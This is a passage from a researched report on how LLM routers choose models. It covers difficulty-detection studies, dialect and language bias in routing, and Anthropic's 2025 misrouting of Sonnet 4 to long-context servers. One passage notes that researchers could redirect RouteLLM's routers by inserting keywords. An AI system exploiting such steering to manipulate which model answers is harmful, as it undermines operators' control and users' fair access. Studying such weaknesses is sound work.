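The third pattern resembles what Kassem and colleagues had found. Most of the commercial routers sent nearly all the questions from a given source to the same model. The sources are the benchmarks behind the test set, such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Wang and colleagues call this pattern semantic matching and measure it with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 if a question's source doesn't help predict the router's choice and 1 if the source fully determines it.

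vLLM's router had the highest value, 0.79, and all the others except Orca were between 0.36 and 0.68. Some concentration is reasonable, because Humanity's Last Exam really is harder than grade-school arithmetic. A router with perfect knowledge of difficulty, choosing between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, would score between 0.19 and 0.31. The router that the researchers built themselves scored as high as many commercial ones, so a high value doesn't prove that a router ignores difficulty.

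A stricter check is to calculate gamma separately within each source, so that recognizing the source doesn't help a router. The commercial routers averaged between −0.12 and 0.21 on this measure. Only Nadir's three-model setting was clearly above zero, and it barely met that standard. The researchers' own router scored between 0.29 and 0.53, even on categories missing from its training data. It could tell a hard mathematics problem from an easy one, which the commercial routers mostly could not.

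Some products deliberately route by the type of question. vLLM's router assigns each question to a category and picks the model with the best record in it. OpenRouter's router identifies the type of task and picks among the models its users have called most often for such tasks in the past week, so it relies on popularity instead of estimating difficulty. Orca had a value of about zero because it spread the questions from each source over dozens of models, and it was the least accurate router. It learns by trial and error, and its 1,000 practice questions may have been too few for choosing among 187 models.

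Benchmarks probably exaggerate the pattern because their questions have recognizable formats, while people's questions to a chatbot are messier and harder to sort. But the translation requests Kassem and colleagues tested came from real conversations, and the open-source routers still sent nearly all of them to GPT-4o.

### How a perfect router can look blind to difficulty

Researchers usually judge routers by accuracy and cost together. Wang and colleagues argue that this practice itself encourages all three patterns, and their argument begins with the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d). For a strong model with ability θ1 and a weak one with ability θ2, the gain from escalating the question is

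gain(d) = σ(θ1 − d) − σ(θ2 − d)

The gain peaks halfway between the two abilities, at d = (θ1 + θ2)/2. Its slope is zero at the peak, which requires σ′(θ2 − d) = σ′(θ1 − d), where σ′ is the steepness of the S-curve. Because the steepness is greatest at zero and falls off equally on both sides, the two values match only when θ1 and θ2 are equally far from d.

With θ1 = 2 and θ2 = 0, the chances of a right answer are as follows.

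| Difficulty d | Weak model | Strong model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Many routers pick the model with the highest predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is the weight the operator gives to cost. With two models, the router escalates a question to the strong model when the predicted gain in accuracy exceeds λ times the extra cost. If that threshold is 0.2 for every question in the table, the router escalates the three in the middle. It leaves the hardest question to the weak model, which will almost certainly get it wrong, and escalates one that the weak model would answer correctly 73% of the time.

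Under this rule those are the right choices, because the strong model would probably fail the hardest question too. But gamma for these five questions is zero. Each of the three escalated questions is harder than the question at −3 and easier than the one at 5, so three pairs are in the right order and three are in the wrong order. A router with perfect predictions can therefore produce a low gamma, just as random choice does.

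The same thing happens with real models. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with gpt-oss-20b, a small and much weaker OpenAI model, and escalated one fifth of the questions at a time. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they escalated the second-hardest fifth than when they escalated the hardest, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. With this pair and a budget of $40 per thousand questions, a router given the true difficulties that always escalated the hardest questions first scored 6.4 points below random choice, partly because the hardest questions also had the longest and most expensive answers. The term that matters in the earlier quality formula is the covariance with the strong model's gain, and difficulty is only a rough guide to that gain.

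Whether the hardest questions should go to the weak model is partly a matter of values. Wang and colleagues believe that users would want the stronger model to try, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They propose an optional correction that gives routers credit for escalating any question that at least half the models fail, whether or not the resulting answer is right. This is sensible when a partly correct answer is useful, as with a long proof or a difficult diagnosis, but it also gives routers credit for paying more for an answer as useless as the weak model's.

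### The effect of charging for length

The rule has a different bias when the cost of an answer depends on its length, favoring questions with short answers. Suppose the strong model costs $20 more per million tokens (word fragments) than the weak one. Escalating a question then costs an extra $0.004 if the answer takes 200 tokens and $0.08 if it takes 4,000. If the strong model raises the chance of a right answer by 0.3 on both, escalating the short question yields 75 extra right answers per dollar and escalating the long one yields 3.75. Even if the gain on the short question were only 0.02, escalating it would yield five extra right answers per dollar, still more than the long one.

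With gpt-oss-20b and Opus 5, escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per thousand questions. That was 1.6 points lower than escalating the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking" and would count every answer at its model's average cost. The label is a little harsh, since a company that pays by the token does get more right answers for its money this way, but people whose questions need long answers would regularly get the weaker model.

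Source routing also benefits from charging real costs instead of average costs, because some benchmarks require much longer answers than others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a router that assigned each source to one model beat random choice at the two lowest budgets under real costs, but tied or lost under average costs.

The mathematics explains how a router that weighs cost would behave, but it fits the commercial results poorly. Length reversal should be strongest when the router gives cost the most weight. Instead, Not Diamond showed a reversal in its quality setting (−0.25) and none in its cost setting (0.29), and Microsoft's router also showed one only in its quality setting. The remaining three cases come from OpenRouter, which picks models by popularity. The companies haven't disclosed enough to show what caused the reversals, and Wang and colleagues only presume that developers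 judge their routers by accuracy and cost.

### Difficulty is hard to read from a question

Another explanation is that routers can't predict which model will succeed, whatever their developers optimize for. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, mostly ignoring cost, so a router gained nothing by saving money on long answers. The five best methods differed by 0.22 points on average. The best router on each benchmark was still between 10.6 and 29.4 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one.

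One of the strongest methods, also one of the simplest, looks up the most similar questions in its training data and picks the model that did best on them. More elaborate routers hardly improved on it, even on hard questions. They also chose nearly the same mix of models for hard questions as for the whole set, mostly picking whichever model was strongest overall, although correct answers to the hard questions were spread more evenly among the models.

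Two good routers could choose different models for up to 70% of questions and still score almost the same, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between them. Accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average when routers were trained on 302,371 questions instead of about 23,000 and used a larger language model, itself trained further, to process them. Lu and colleagues suspect that the text of a question doesn't contain enough information, and that a router may also need the beginning of a model's answer.

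The oracle's score is an unfair target because it includes questions that a model answered correctly only by luck. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers ran each model ten times and counted a question as solved only if most attempts succeeded. About 93% of the gap remained. Wang and colleagues asked each model only once, so their difficulty scores contain some of the same noise, although averaging over 26 models reduces it.

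Their attempt to predict difficulty also supports this. On familiar categories, their best method's predictions had a gamma of 0.59 with true difficulty. On categories missing from the training data, gamma fell to 0.12, and ten times as much training data didn't improve the predictions within a source. A router trained mostly on hard mathematics may learn that mathematics is hard and then escalate 7 + 5, which could explain what Kassem and colleagues saw.

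*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that good routers mostly recognize categories. With 20 small models to choose from, the leading methods did about as well as sending all of a dataset's questions to the model that was best on that dataset. On questions that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers picked a model that could answer less than a quarter of the time.

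Recognizing categories can still be worthwhile. Choosing among 13 larger models, the best routers that Li and colleagues tested were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy, with each router at its most favorable setting. OpenRouter's accuracy was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's, but it chose from a different set of models, which the researchers couldn't control. In *RouterArena*, Lu and colleagues found two routers that cut costs by roughly 35% and lost less than 2% in accuracy, although most of the 12 they tested relied too heavily on their strongest model.

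Lu and colleagues also reworded questions, replaced words with synonyms and added typing errors, and found that the commercial routers and several academic ones often changed their choice of model. RouteLLM was the most stable in this test, even though Kassem and colleagues could redirect its routers by adding keywords. Both results make sense if RouteLLM responds to subject matter, which a programming term changes but a spelling mistake doesn't. It may also have looked stable because it sent most questions to the same model. Differences in wording between dialects could affect the choices of the less stable routers too.

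### What a wrong choice costs

The harm these errors do to answers depends on which models are in the roster. If a product had only Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, which were 1.6 points apart on the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, even a very bad router would lower average answer quality only slightly. Raising the random router's budget from $10 to $40 per thousand questions lifted its accuracy by 0.3 points, and perfect knowledge of difficulty added at most another 0.2.

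The commercial routers lost up to ten points because the models they chose from varied much more in quality. Not Diamond sent 182 questions to Mistral NeMo, the weakest model it picked, and Orca sent a few to versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Gemini 3.7 Flash could have answered these questions much better, but most of the routers used it too little or not at all.

The test also leaves out much of what people do with chatbots. All the questions were in English, with no earlier conversation. Changing models during a long conversation takes extra computation, because the new model has to process everything said so far. The routers also received the 100 tool-use questions without descriptions of the tools, because their interfaces reject or ignore them, so they had less information on those questions than they might in a real product.

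## Whether dialect and language change which model answers

Wang and colleagues tested commercial routers only with English benchmark questions. People also ask for the same information in dialect, in second-language English or in another language, and a router that reacts to wording may send their questions to a different model. Several researchers tested this in 2026, all with routers they had built or simulated.

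### Shorter questions look easier

In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) built a very simple difficulty router. It counts the tokens in a text, then sends short texts to the weakest of three model tiers and long ones to the strongest. Koul set the two length cutoffs to divide a set of standard English texts into thirds.

The main test used 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. In about 95% of the pairs, both versions went to the same tier. The learner's version went to a weaker tier than the correction in 1,272 pairs (3.4%) and to a stronger one in 474 (1.3%).

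Koul's explanation is that learners leave out articles and prepositions, which makes their sentences shorter and, to this router, simpler. African American English can have the same effect by dropping auxiliary verbs, so that "when did X air" becomes "when X air". Losing one word only matters if the text was already close to a boundary, which is why so few sentences moved. (The length reversal that Wang and colleagues found is a separate effect, because it concerns the length of the answer.)

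The corpus also contains 988 sentences by native speakers, with corrections. Uncorrected, 20 of these went to a lower model tier than their corrected versions and 7 went to a higher one. That is about the same ratio as for the learners, although Koul calls the disparity among native speakers much weaker. Correcting a sentence apparently tends to lengthen it whoever wrote it, but learners' sentences crossed a boundary between tiers more often.

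These sentences came from people's writing. To get closer to what people ask a chatbot, Koul took 300 factual questions that people had typed into a search engine and used rule-based software to convert them into African American and Indian English. Koul then used Claude Opus to check whether each question had kept its meaning, which left 279.

| Text compared with standard English | Pairs | To a weaker tier | To a stronger tier |
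|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | 37,704 | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Native speakers' sentences | 988 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Questions in African American English | 279 | 24% | 15% |
| Questions in Indian English | 279 | 36% | 12% |

The shares are much higher for the questions because most of them were nearly the same length. This put the boundaries close together, so a change of one or two words was often enough to cross one. The percentages depend heavily on the mix of texts, and Koul claims only the direction of the effect.

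Koul also tried three other measures of difficulty: the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure and two readability formulas, Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning fog. On the learners' sentences, all three reversed the effect. With Flesch-Kincaid, 1,147 sentences went down and 2,194 went up, because errors and missing punctuation made the writing look more complex. On the converted questions, grammatical depth and Gunning fog showed no significant difference, but with Flesch-Kincaid, Indian English went up more often than down. Whether a dialect speaker gets a weaker or stronger model could therefore depend on how the router measures difficulty.

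Length is even less reliable across languages, because which languages look longer depends on whether the router counts characters or tokens. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) uses 322 short customer-support messages in 12 languages, all written by a language model. The median message has 37 characters in Korean and 160 in Spanish. But a tokenizer built for English splits the median Portuguese message into 28 tokens and the median Bengali one into 160. A router that counted characters would tend to send Korean messages to a weaker model, while one that counted these tokens would tend to send Bengali messages to a stronger one.

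### Did the answers get worse?

Because three models answered all 279 questions in all three versions, Koul could measure the model gap and the routing gap separately. To measure the model gap, Koul kept the model the same and changed the wording.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
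| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

Claude Opus lost 8 points on African American English and 12 on Indian English. Both losses are statistically significant, as is the 8B model's loss on Indian English. The smallest model may have been too weak to show a gap. It is unclear which model checked the meanings, because Koul writes that it was not one of the three being routed but names Claude Opus in both roles.

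Koul measured the routing gap by keeping the wording the same and changing the model. For example, if the router sent an Indian English question to the 8B model and its standard version to Claude Opus, Koul compared the two models' answers to the Indian English question. On African American English questions, the models the router picked scored 43.0%, and the models it picked for the standard versions scored 42.3%. For Indian English, the scores were 34.1% and 34.8%. These percentages fit 120, 118, 95 and 97 right answers out of 279, so each pair of scores differs by two questions, and neither difference is significant.

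A larger loss would have been unsurprising. The router moved a net 67 of the 279 Indian English questions (24%) to a lower tier, and the gap between tiers was 8 to 23 points. Moving that many questions down one tier at random would have lowered the score by roughly two to five points. Koul suspects that a better model would not have changed the answer to most of the questions that moved. With so few questions, the test could also have missed a loss of a few points by chance. Koul recommends repeating it with questions that vary more in length.

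Other evidence on the model gap is mixed. *EnDive* (2025), a benchmark of five English dialects, includes results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. On logic problems, the model scored about 12 points lower in dialect than in standard English, but on a test of cause and effect it scored about the same in both. On GSM8K word problems, it scored 33–36% in dialect and 89% in standard English when it answered directly, but the gap disappeared when it reasoned step by step. The drop is so large and uniform across the five dialects that it may be partly an artifact of the prompt. If it is real, dialect speakers gain more than others from a reasoning model and are harmed more when a router sends their questions to a model that doesn't reason.

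### When the small model is less sure in one language

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on languages. It simulated a cascade that escalates a multiple-choice question when the small model has low confidence, measured as the difference between the probabilities of its two most probable answers. The router pooled the questions from all languages and escalated the half with the smallest differences.

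The study used pairs of models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2), three tests and four languages: English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Across the nine family-test combinations, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3 to 30 points. The two widest gaps were on Belebele, a reading test with the same 900 questions in each language.

| Belebele | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu |
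|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, share escalated | 28% | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3, gain from the larger model, in points | 16 | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2, share escalated | 42% | 68% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2, gain from the larger model, in points | 36 | 23 | 23 | 24 |

On average, the router sent 44% of English questions to the larger model, compared with between 51% and 53% of questions in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, which have less training data. The small models' confidence was often higher in English, so fewer English questions were escalated. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations, Bengali in three, Urdu in one and Hindi in none.

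With Qwen3, it made sense to escalate English questions less often, because the small model already answered 72% of them correctly and the larger one had less to add than in the other languages. Llama's larger model helped most in English, yet English questions had the lowest share of escalations and Bengali questions the highest. Low confidence showed where the small model struggled, which wasn't always where the larger one would do much better.

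On a third test, of academic knowledge and reasoning, the small models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model would correct. The share of questions sent to the larger model still differed between languages by 5 to 11 percentage points, with little or no gain in accuracy over random routing to justify the difference.

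### Equal access and equal results

The unequal shares are easy to remove. Hossen and colleagues did so by escalating the least confident half of the questions within each language instead of pooling the languages. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations. With Qwen3, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on Belebele and raised it by 0.4 points on the test of knowledge and reasoning.

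English gained an average of 1.35 points over pooled routing, while the other three languages lost 0.3 to 0.6 points. But English already had the highest accuracy, at 61% compared with 48–52% for the others. In the language with the lowest accuracy, equal quotas made results worse in five combinations, left them unchanged in three and improved them by 0.15 points in one.

With pooled routing, Qwen3 scored 81.6% on Belebele in English and 58.1% in Bengali, a difference of 23.5 points. If both languages had used the same mix of models, set at the average of their escalation shares, the difference would have been about 27.5 points (the model gap). Routing therefore narrowed the difference by about 4 points (a routing gap of about −4).

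Even a quota that kept every English question with the small Qwen3 model and sent every other question to the larger one would have left English two to three points ahead. An equal quota is a reasonable rule if a company has promised all its customers the same access to its best model. But to give answers of equal quality, the company needs a model that is better at Bengali.

These results come from multiple-choice tests of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those in most commercial products. Hossen and colleagues calculated the routing from stored answers, with equal numbers of questions in each language. In a product with mostly English traffic, the same ranking could produce different shares.

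### A router trained only on English

A router trained on English data may also misjudge questions in other languages. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems into nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. Their router takes a small model's internal activations, recorded before that model starts to answer, and uses them to predict how likely each of eight model configurations is to solve the problem.

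One version of the router was trained on English problems and another on the same number of problems spread over all ten languages. Both were then set to ignore cost and pick the model with the highest predicted chance of solving each problem. The English-trained version solved 80.8% of the test problems and the multilingual one 86.6%. The strongest model alone solved 85.9%.

The English version often picked cheaper models and cut costs by a third, even though this setting gave no weight to saving money. It still ranked problems from easy to hard fairly well in other languages, but its probabilities were unreliable. A predicted success rate of 70% could correspond to a different actual rate in Turkish than in English, so comparisons between models went wrong. When Paganelli and colleagues corrected the scale of the probabilities using examples from all ten languages, the success rate rose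 to 85.0%.

In this experiment, unlike Koul's, routing itself caused a substantial loss. The figures are averages over ten languages, so they don't show which speakers' answers worsened most. They also cover only machine-translated mathematics problems and open models with up to 20 billion parameters.

### What products on the market do

Amazon's router, which Kassem and colleagues tested with English questions, has been on general sale since 22 April 2025, according to *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* lists among the router's limitations that it is "only optimized for English prompts". This is a warning from the manufacturer, not a measurement, but it fits what Paganelli and colleagues found.

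Some companies send their requests to AI providers through software called a gateway, and many gateways include a router. The default method in LiteLLM's *Auto Routing* scores each request on seven features and sends anything below 0.15 to the lowest tier. Length has a weight of only 10% and matters only for prompts under 15 or over 400 tokens, so the effect that Koul measured would be small here. Programming terms, technical vocabulary and reasoning phrases such as "step by step" together account for 80% of the weight, and two or more reasoning phrases send a request straight to the top tier. The default scorer in Bifrost's *Complexity Router*, another gateway, works similarly.

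All the example keywords in both companies' documentation are English. Unless the full lists include translations, a hard question in Turkish could match no keywords, score about zero and go to the cheapest model. Even in English, a request to prove that the halting problem is undecidable, a classic computer science theorem, scored no higher than zero in LiteLLM and went to the smallest model in a tutorial by WiLine. An English speaker can fix that by adding "step by step" and "analyze", but their Turkish equivalents may have no effect.

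The problem is avoidable. One open-source router on pkg.go.dev, a directory of Go software, has keyword lists in English, Chinese, Japanese and other languages. LiteLLM and Bifrost also let companies replace the keywords with a model that classifies each request. One option is Laya, a family of small classifiers with separate English and multilingual versions. When Khan and K S used Laya to assign their support messages to one of three departments, the English version was right 61% of the time and the multilingual version 77%. Extra training raised the best version to 97%. Sorting messages by department is easier than judging their difficulty, so these figures show only that the choice of classifier matters a lot outside English.

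Every response from Amazon's router includes the name of the chosen model. An outsider could therefore send it matched questions in several languages or dialects and count how often questions in each reach the stronger model, but nobody seems to have published such an audit of any deployed router.

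## Misrouting by context length: Claude Sonnet 4 in August and September 2025

Quality can also depend on which server handles a request. In August and September 2025, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones, and the answers were worse. Neither a difficulty-based router nor a safety classifier had selected these requests.

### Why long inputs get their own servers

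While a model processes a text, the server stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a server sets aside room for the longest input it accepts, cutting the limit from 64,000 tokens to 8,000 lets the same memory hold eight times as many conversations.

*Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting a fleet of identical machines into one pool for short requests and another for long ones. In the data it uses from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 80% of requests fit in 2,000 tokens. Suppose a share α of requests goes to the short pool, where each machine handles ρ times as many requests per second. The provider then needs only (1 − α) + α/ρ of its former machines, a saving of α(1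 − 1/ρ). With α = 0.8 and ρ = 4, the saving is 60%, although it fell to 42% in a simulation that included queues and uneven load.

As in difficulty routing, a crude measure of length can disadvantage some languages. To save time, the router in this design estimates the number of tokens from the size of the text in bytes. English has about 4.5 bytes per token, program code 3.5, and Chinese, Japanese and Korean about 2. A router that assumed 4 bytes per token for all text would estimate a 24,000-byte Chinese text at 6,000 tokens instead of about 12,000, and could send it to a pool that can't hold it. Using a separate ratio for each type of text cut such errors from 4.1% of requests to under 1%.

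When one pool is overloaded, the design sends requests to the other if they fit. Liu and colleagues consider a short request in the long pool harmless apart from the wasted capacity. This is true only if both pools answer short requests equally well, which was not the case for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic hasn't published how it divides its servers, but long inputs clearly cost it more. When it raised Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, it charged twice as much per input token for prompts over 200,000 tokens because of the extra computation (*Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, 2025). It probably still served long requests separately in January 2026, when it reported an incident that affected only the long-context version of a later model, Sonnet 4.5 (*Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context*, 2026).

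### How a setting for long inputs can make short answers worse

Many language models keep track of word order by rotation. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, arranges the numbers in pairs and turns each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, and that difference depends on how far apart the tokens are. In the usual scheme, pair f in a list of d numbers turns by 10,000^(−2f/d) radians per token, so some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. In a text longer than any in the model's training data, the slow pairs reach unfamiliar angles and the answers can go wrong.

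Context-extension methods slow the rotation so that longer texts stay within the range the model learned. The simplest version slows every pair equally. If it slows them by a factor of four, two tokens 400 positions apart get the angles the model learned for tokens 100 apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular refinement that slows some pairs more than others and needs a tenth as much training text as earlier methods. But the altered angles also apply to short texts, which don't need them.

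Qwen's *vLLM*, a guide to running Alibaba's Qwen models on the open-source vLLM software, warns about this. vLLM applies the same YaRN scaling factor whatever the input length, "potentially impacting performance on shorter texts". Qwen therefore advises leaving YaRN off if inputs average no more than 32,768 tokens. A member of the Qwen team wrote in the forum thread *Clarifications on how to use YaRN* that accuracy at shorter lengths may degrade, so the concern is quality and not just speed. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, a guide to a newer model, also recommends YaRN only for operators who serve long prompts. For that model, YaRN extends the context window from 262,144 tokens to about a million, an expansion similar in size to Sonnet 4's.

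The factor is hard to change during a conversation. According to an answer in another forum thread, *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM*, the software rotates the numbers before storing them, so a new factor would invalidate the stored values. It is therefore practical to fix one factor per server and send short requests to other servers.

In *AdaRoPE*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stretched the context windows of two small open models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and measured the damage. The table shows the models' scores with YaRN alone and with YaRN plus further training on long books. RULER tests how well a model finds and uses information in a text.

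| Model and test | Original | YaRN | YaRN and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, seven short language tests | 64.8 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, RULER with 8,000 tokens | 82.4 | 75.8 | 83.3 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, seven short language tests | 64.9 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, RULER with 8,000 tokens | 48.5 | 24.7 | 33.8 |

The loss on ordinary short tasks was about two points, and further training recovered most of it in the larger model. The loss can be smaller when the context window is stretched less. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024), a Llama 2 model extended to 16,000 tokens with YaRN lost at most 0.53 points on average across four short tests. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) explains that a newer method, LongRoPE2, is meant to avoid the loss by training on short texts with the original rotation and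 on long ones with the slower rotation.

Altered position encoding is a plausible explanation for Sonnet 4's poor answers, but the measurements of its effect come from much smaller models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that it was the cause. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't explain why the long-context servers did worse on short requests or state how much worse they did. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. Shortcuts for saving memory on long texts could also have been responsible.

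### From 0.8% of requests to 16%

The fault began on 5 August, when the long-context servers were already configured for a 1-million-token window that Anthropic hadn't yet released. At first, 0.8% of requests were misrouted. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent more short requests to these servers, and the misrouted share rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

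Amazon and Google also offer Sonnet 4 through their cloud services, where misrouting was much rarer.

| Platform | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Fix fully rolled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 16 September |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak | 18 September |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | less than 0.0004% | 16 September |

The misrouting on Vertex AI began on 27 August, the day after the long context window became available there. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, but the rollout took two weeks. Anthropic declared the problem resolved on 9 September in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), a week before it finished repairing its own platform.

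### Sticky routing: bad answers for a few users

If the wrong server handled one request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Providers often use sticky routing, which sends follow-ups to the same server, because that server may still have the conversation in its cache.

Sticky routing changes how misrouted requests are spread among users, but not how many there are. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 1% of all requests, or 500, go to the wrong server. If the load balancer chooses a server afresh for each request, about 395 users get at least one misrouted answer, but few get more than two. If each user stays on the server that handled their first request, 10 users get all 50 of their answers from the wrong server and the other 990 get none.

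Sonnet 4 was somewhere in between, since Anthropic says only that follow-ups were "likely" to go to the same server. The Claude Code figure also suggests that misrouted requests were somewhat concentrated among certain users. If each request had been routed independently, with a 0.8% chance of misrouting, a user would have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request after 45 requests. Programming tools can send that many in a single session, because each file the model reads or command it runs may require another request. Without stickiness, most regular users would probably have been affected at least once.

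A user whose requests kept going to the wrong server could repeat a question, get another poor answer and reasonably conclude that the model had become worse, while someone else could try the same question and find nothing wrong. Both would be describing their experience accurately. Anthropic describes the reports it received as confusing and contradictory.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the fault

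Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried the change on a small group. These tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even if the wrong servers scored 20 points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests would reduce the average by only 0.16 points, which is hard to distinguish from random variation between test runs, and a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would have shown no drop from misrouting.

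Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them to what looked like a standard load-balancing change.

Two unrelated bugs made the complaints harder to interpret. The first, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program might have an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The second came from a rewrite of the token selection code and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. Its effects changed with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the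 same prompt could fail once and then work.

A Thai word in an English answer was a clear sign of the first bug, but a merely poor answer from Sonnet 4 in late August could have come from any of the three faults or from the model's ordinary errors. The cloud platforms were a useful comparison because only the routing fault affected them, but it was so rare there that few customers would have noticed it.

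Anthropic disclosed the faults in stages. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that it had reported a 56.5-hour fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 before it disclosed the Sonnet and Haiku problems on 9 September. The company added Opus 3 to the list three days later and published the postmortem on 17 September.

### What Anthropic changed and what it denied

Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty method of selecting tokens, and planned better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which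 check small pieces of code automatically, and the heavy reliance on evaluations. His criticism concerned the token-selection bug, but it applies to routing too. A simple count of short requests arriving at long-context servers, which the postmortem doesn't mention, could have revealed the misrouting without measuring answer quality.

Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality on purpose to save computing power. The company replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The detailed account of the bugs makes an accident more likely, but outsiders can't check the broader promise. That promise is also stronger than the denial on 9 September that Anthropic ever "intentionally" degrades quality. If a provider let an overloaded short pool pass requests to a worse long pool, as in the design by Liu and colleagues, quality would fall with demand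 even if nobody intended it. Taken literally, the later statement rules this out for Claude.

### How a length fault can look like a weak topic

Requests were meant to be routed only by length, with short ones going to the ordinary servers and long ones to the servers for the 1-million-token window. The fault sent some of the short requests to the long-context servers. Long requests couldn't be misrouted this way because they already belonged there. Unlike the GPT-5 outage, the fault didn't affect difficult questions in particular, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that the subject of a request made any difference.

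A topic could still seem weaker if its prompts were shorter. Suppose the wrong servers score 20 points lower and receive 16% of short requests. A topic with only short prompts loses 3.2 points. A topic loses only 1.6 if half its prompts include documents long enough to belong on the long-context servers, so routing creates a gap of 1.6 points between the two. The real effect was probably smaller most of the time. If the boundary between short and long was 200,000 tokens, where the price rose, almost every question on every topic counted as short.

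Sticky routing could produce larger differences by chance. In a hypothetical test, ten people ask Sonnet 4 100 chemistry questions each, ten others ask it 100 history questions each, and everyone stays on the server they started with. The model scores 80% on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If three of the chemistry testers and none of the history testers are on the wrong servers, chemistry scores 74% and history 80%. With a 16% chance of starting on the wrong server, random assignment would typically shift each topic's score by about 2.3 points, compared with about 0.2 points if every question went to a newly chosen server. Asking the same testers more questions wouldn't remove the larger error, because each would stay on the same server.

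Programming could easily have looked like such a weak topic in August 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* describes a wave of criticism of Claude Code. Claude Code users send many requests in long sessions, so a sticky fault has more chances to affect them, and they notice mistakes when a program won't run. Anthropic published the share of affected users only for Claude Code, so its figures can't show whether programmers were hit harder than anyone else.

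## Moving sensitive and emotional conversations to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began deliberately switching models in ChatGPT based on the subject of a message. A GPT-5 model could answer an emotional or sensitive message even if the user had picked GPT-4o. The misrouting of Sonnet 4, by contrast, was accidental and unrelated to what people asked about.

### The plan of 2 September 2025

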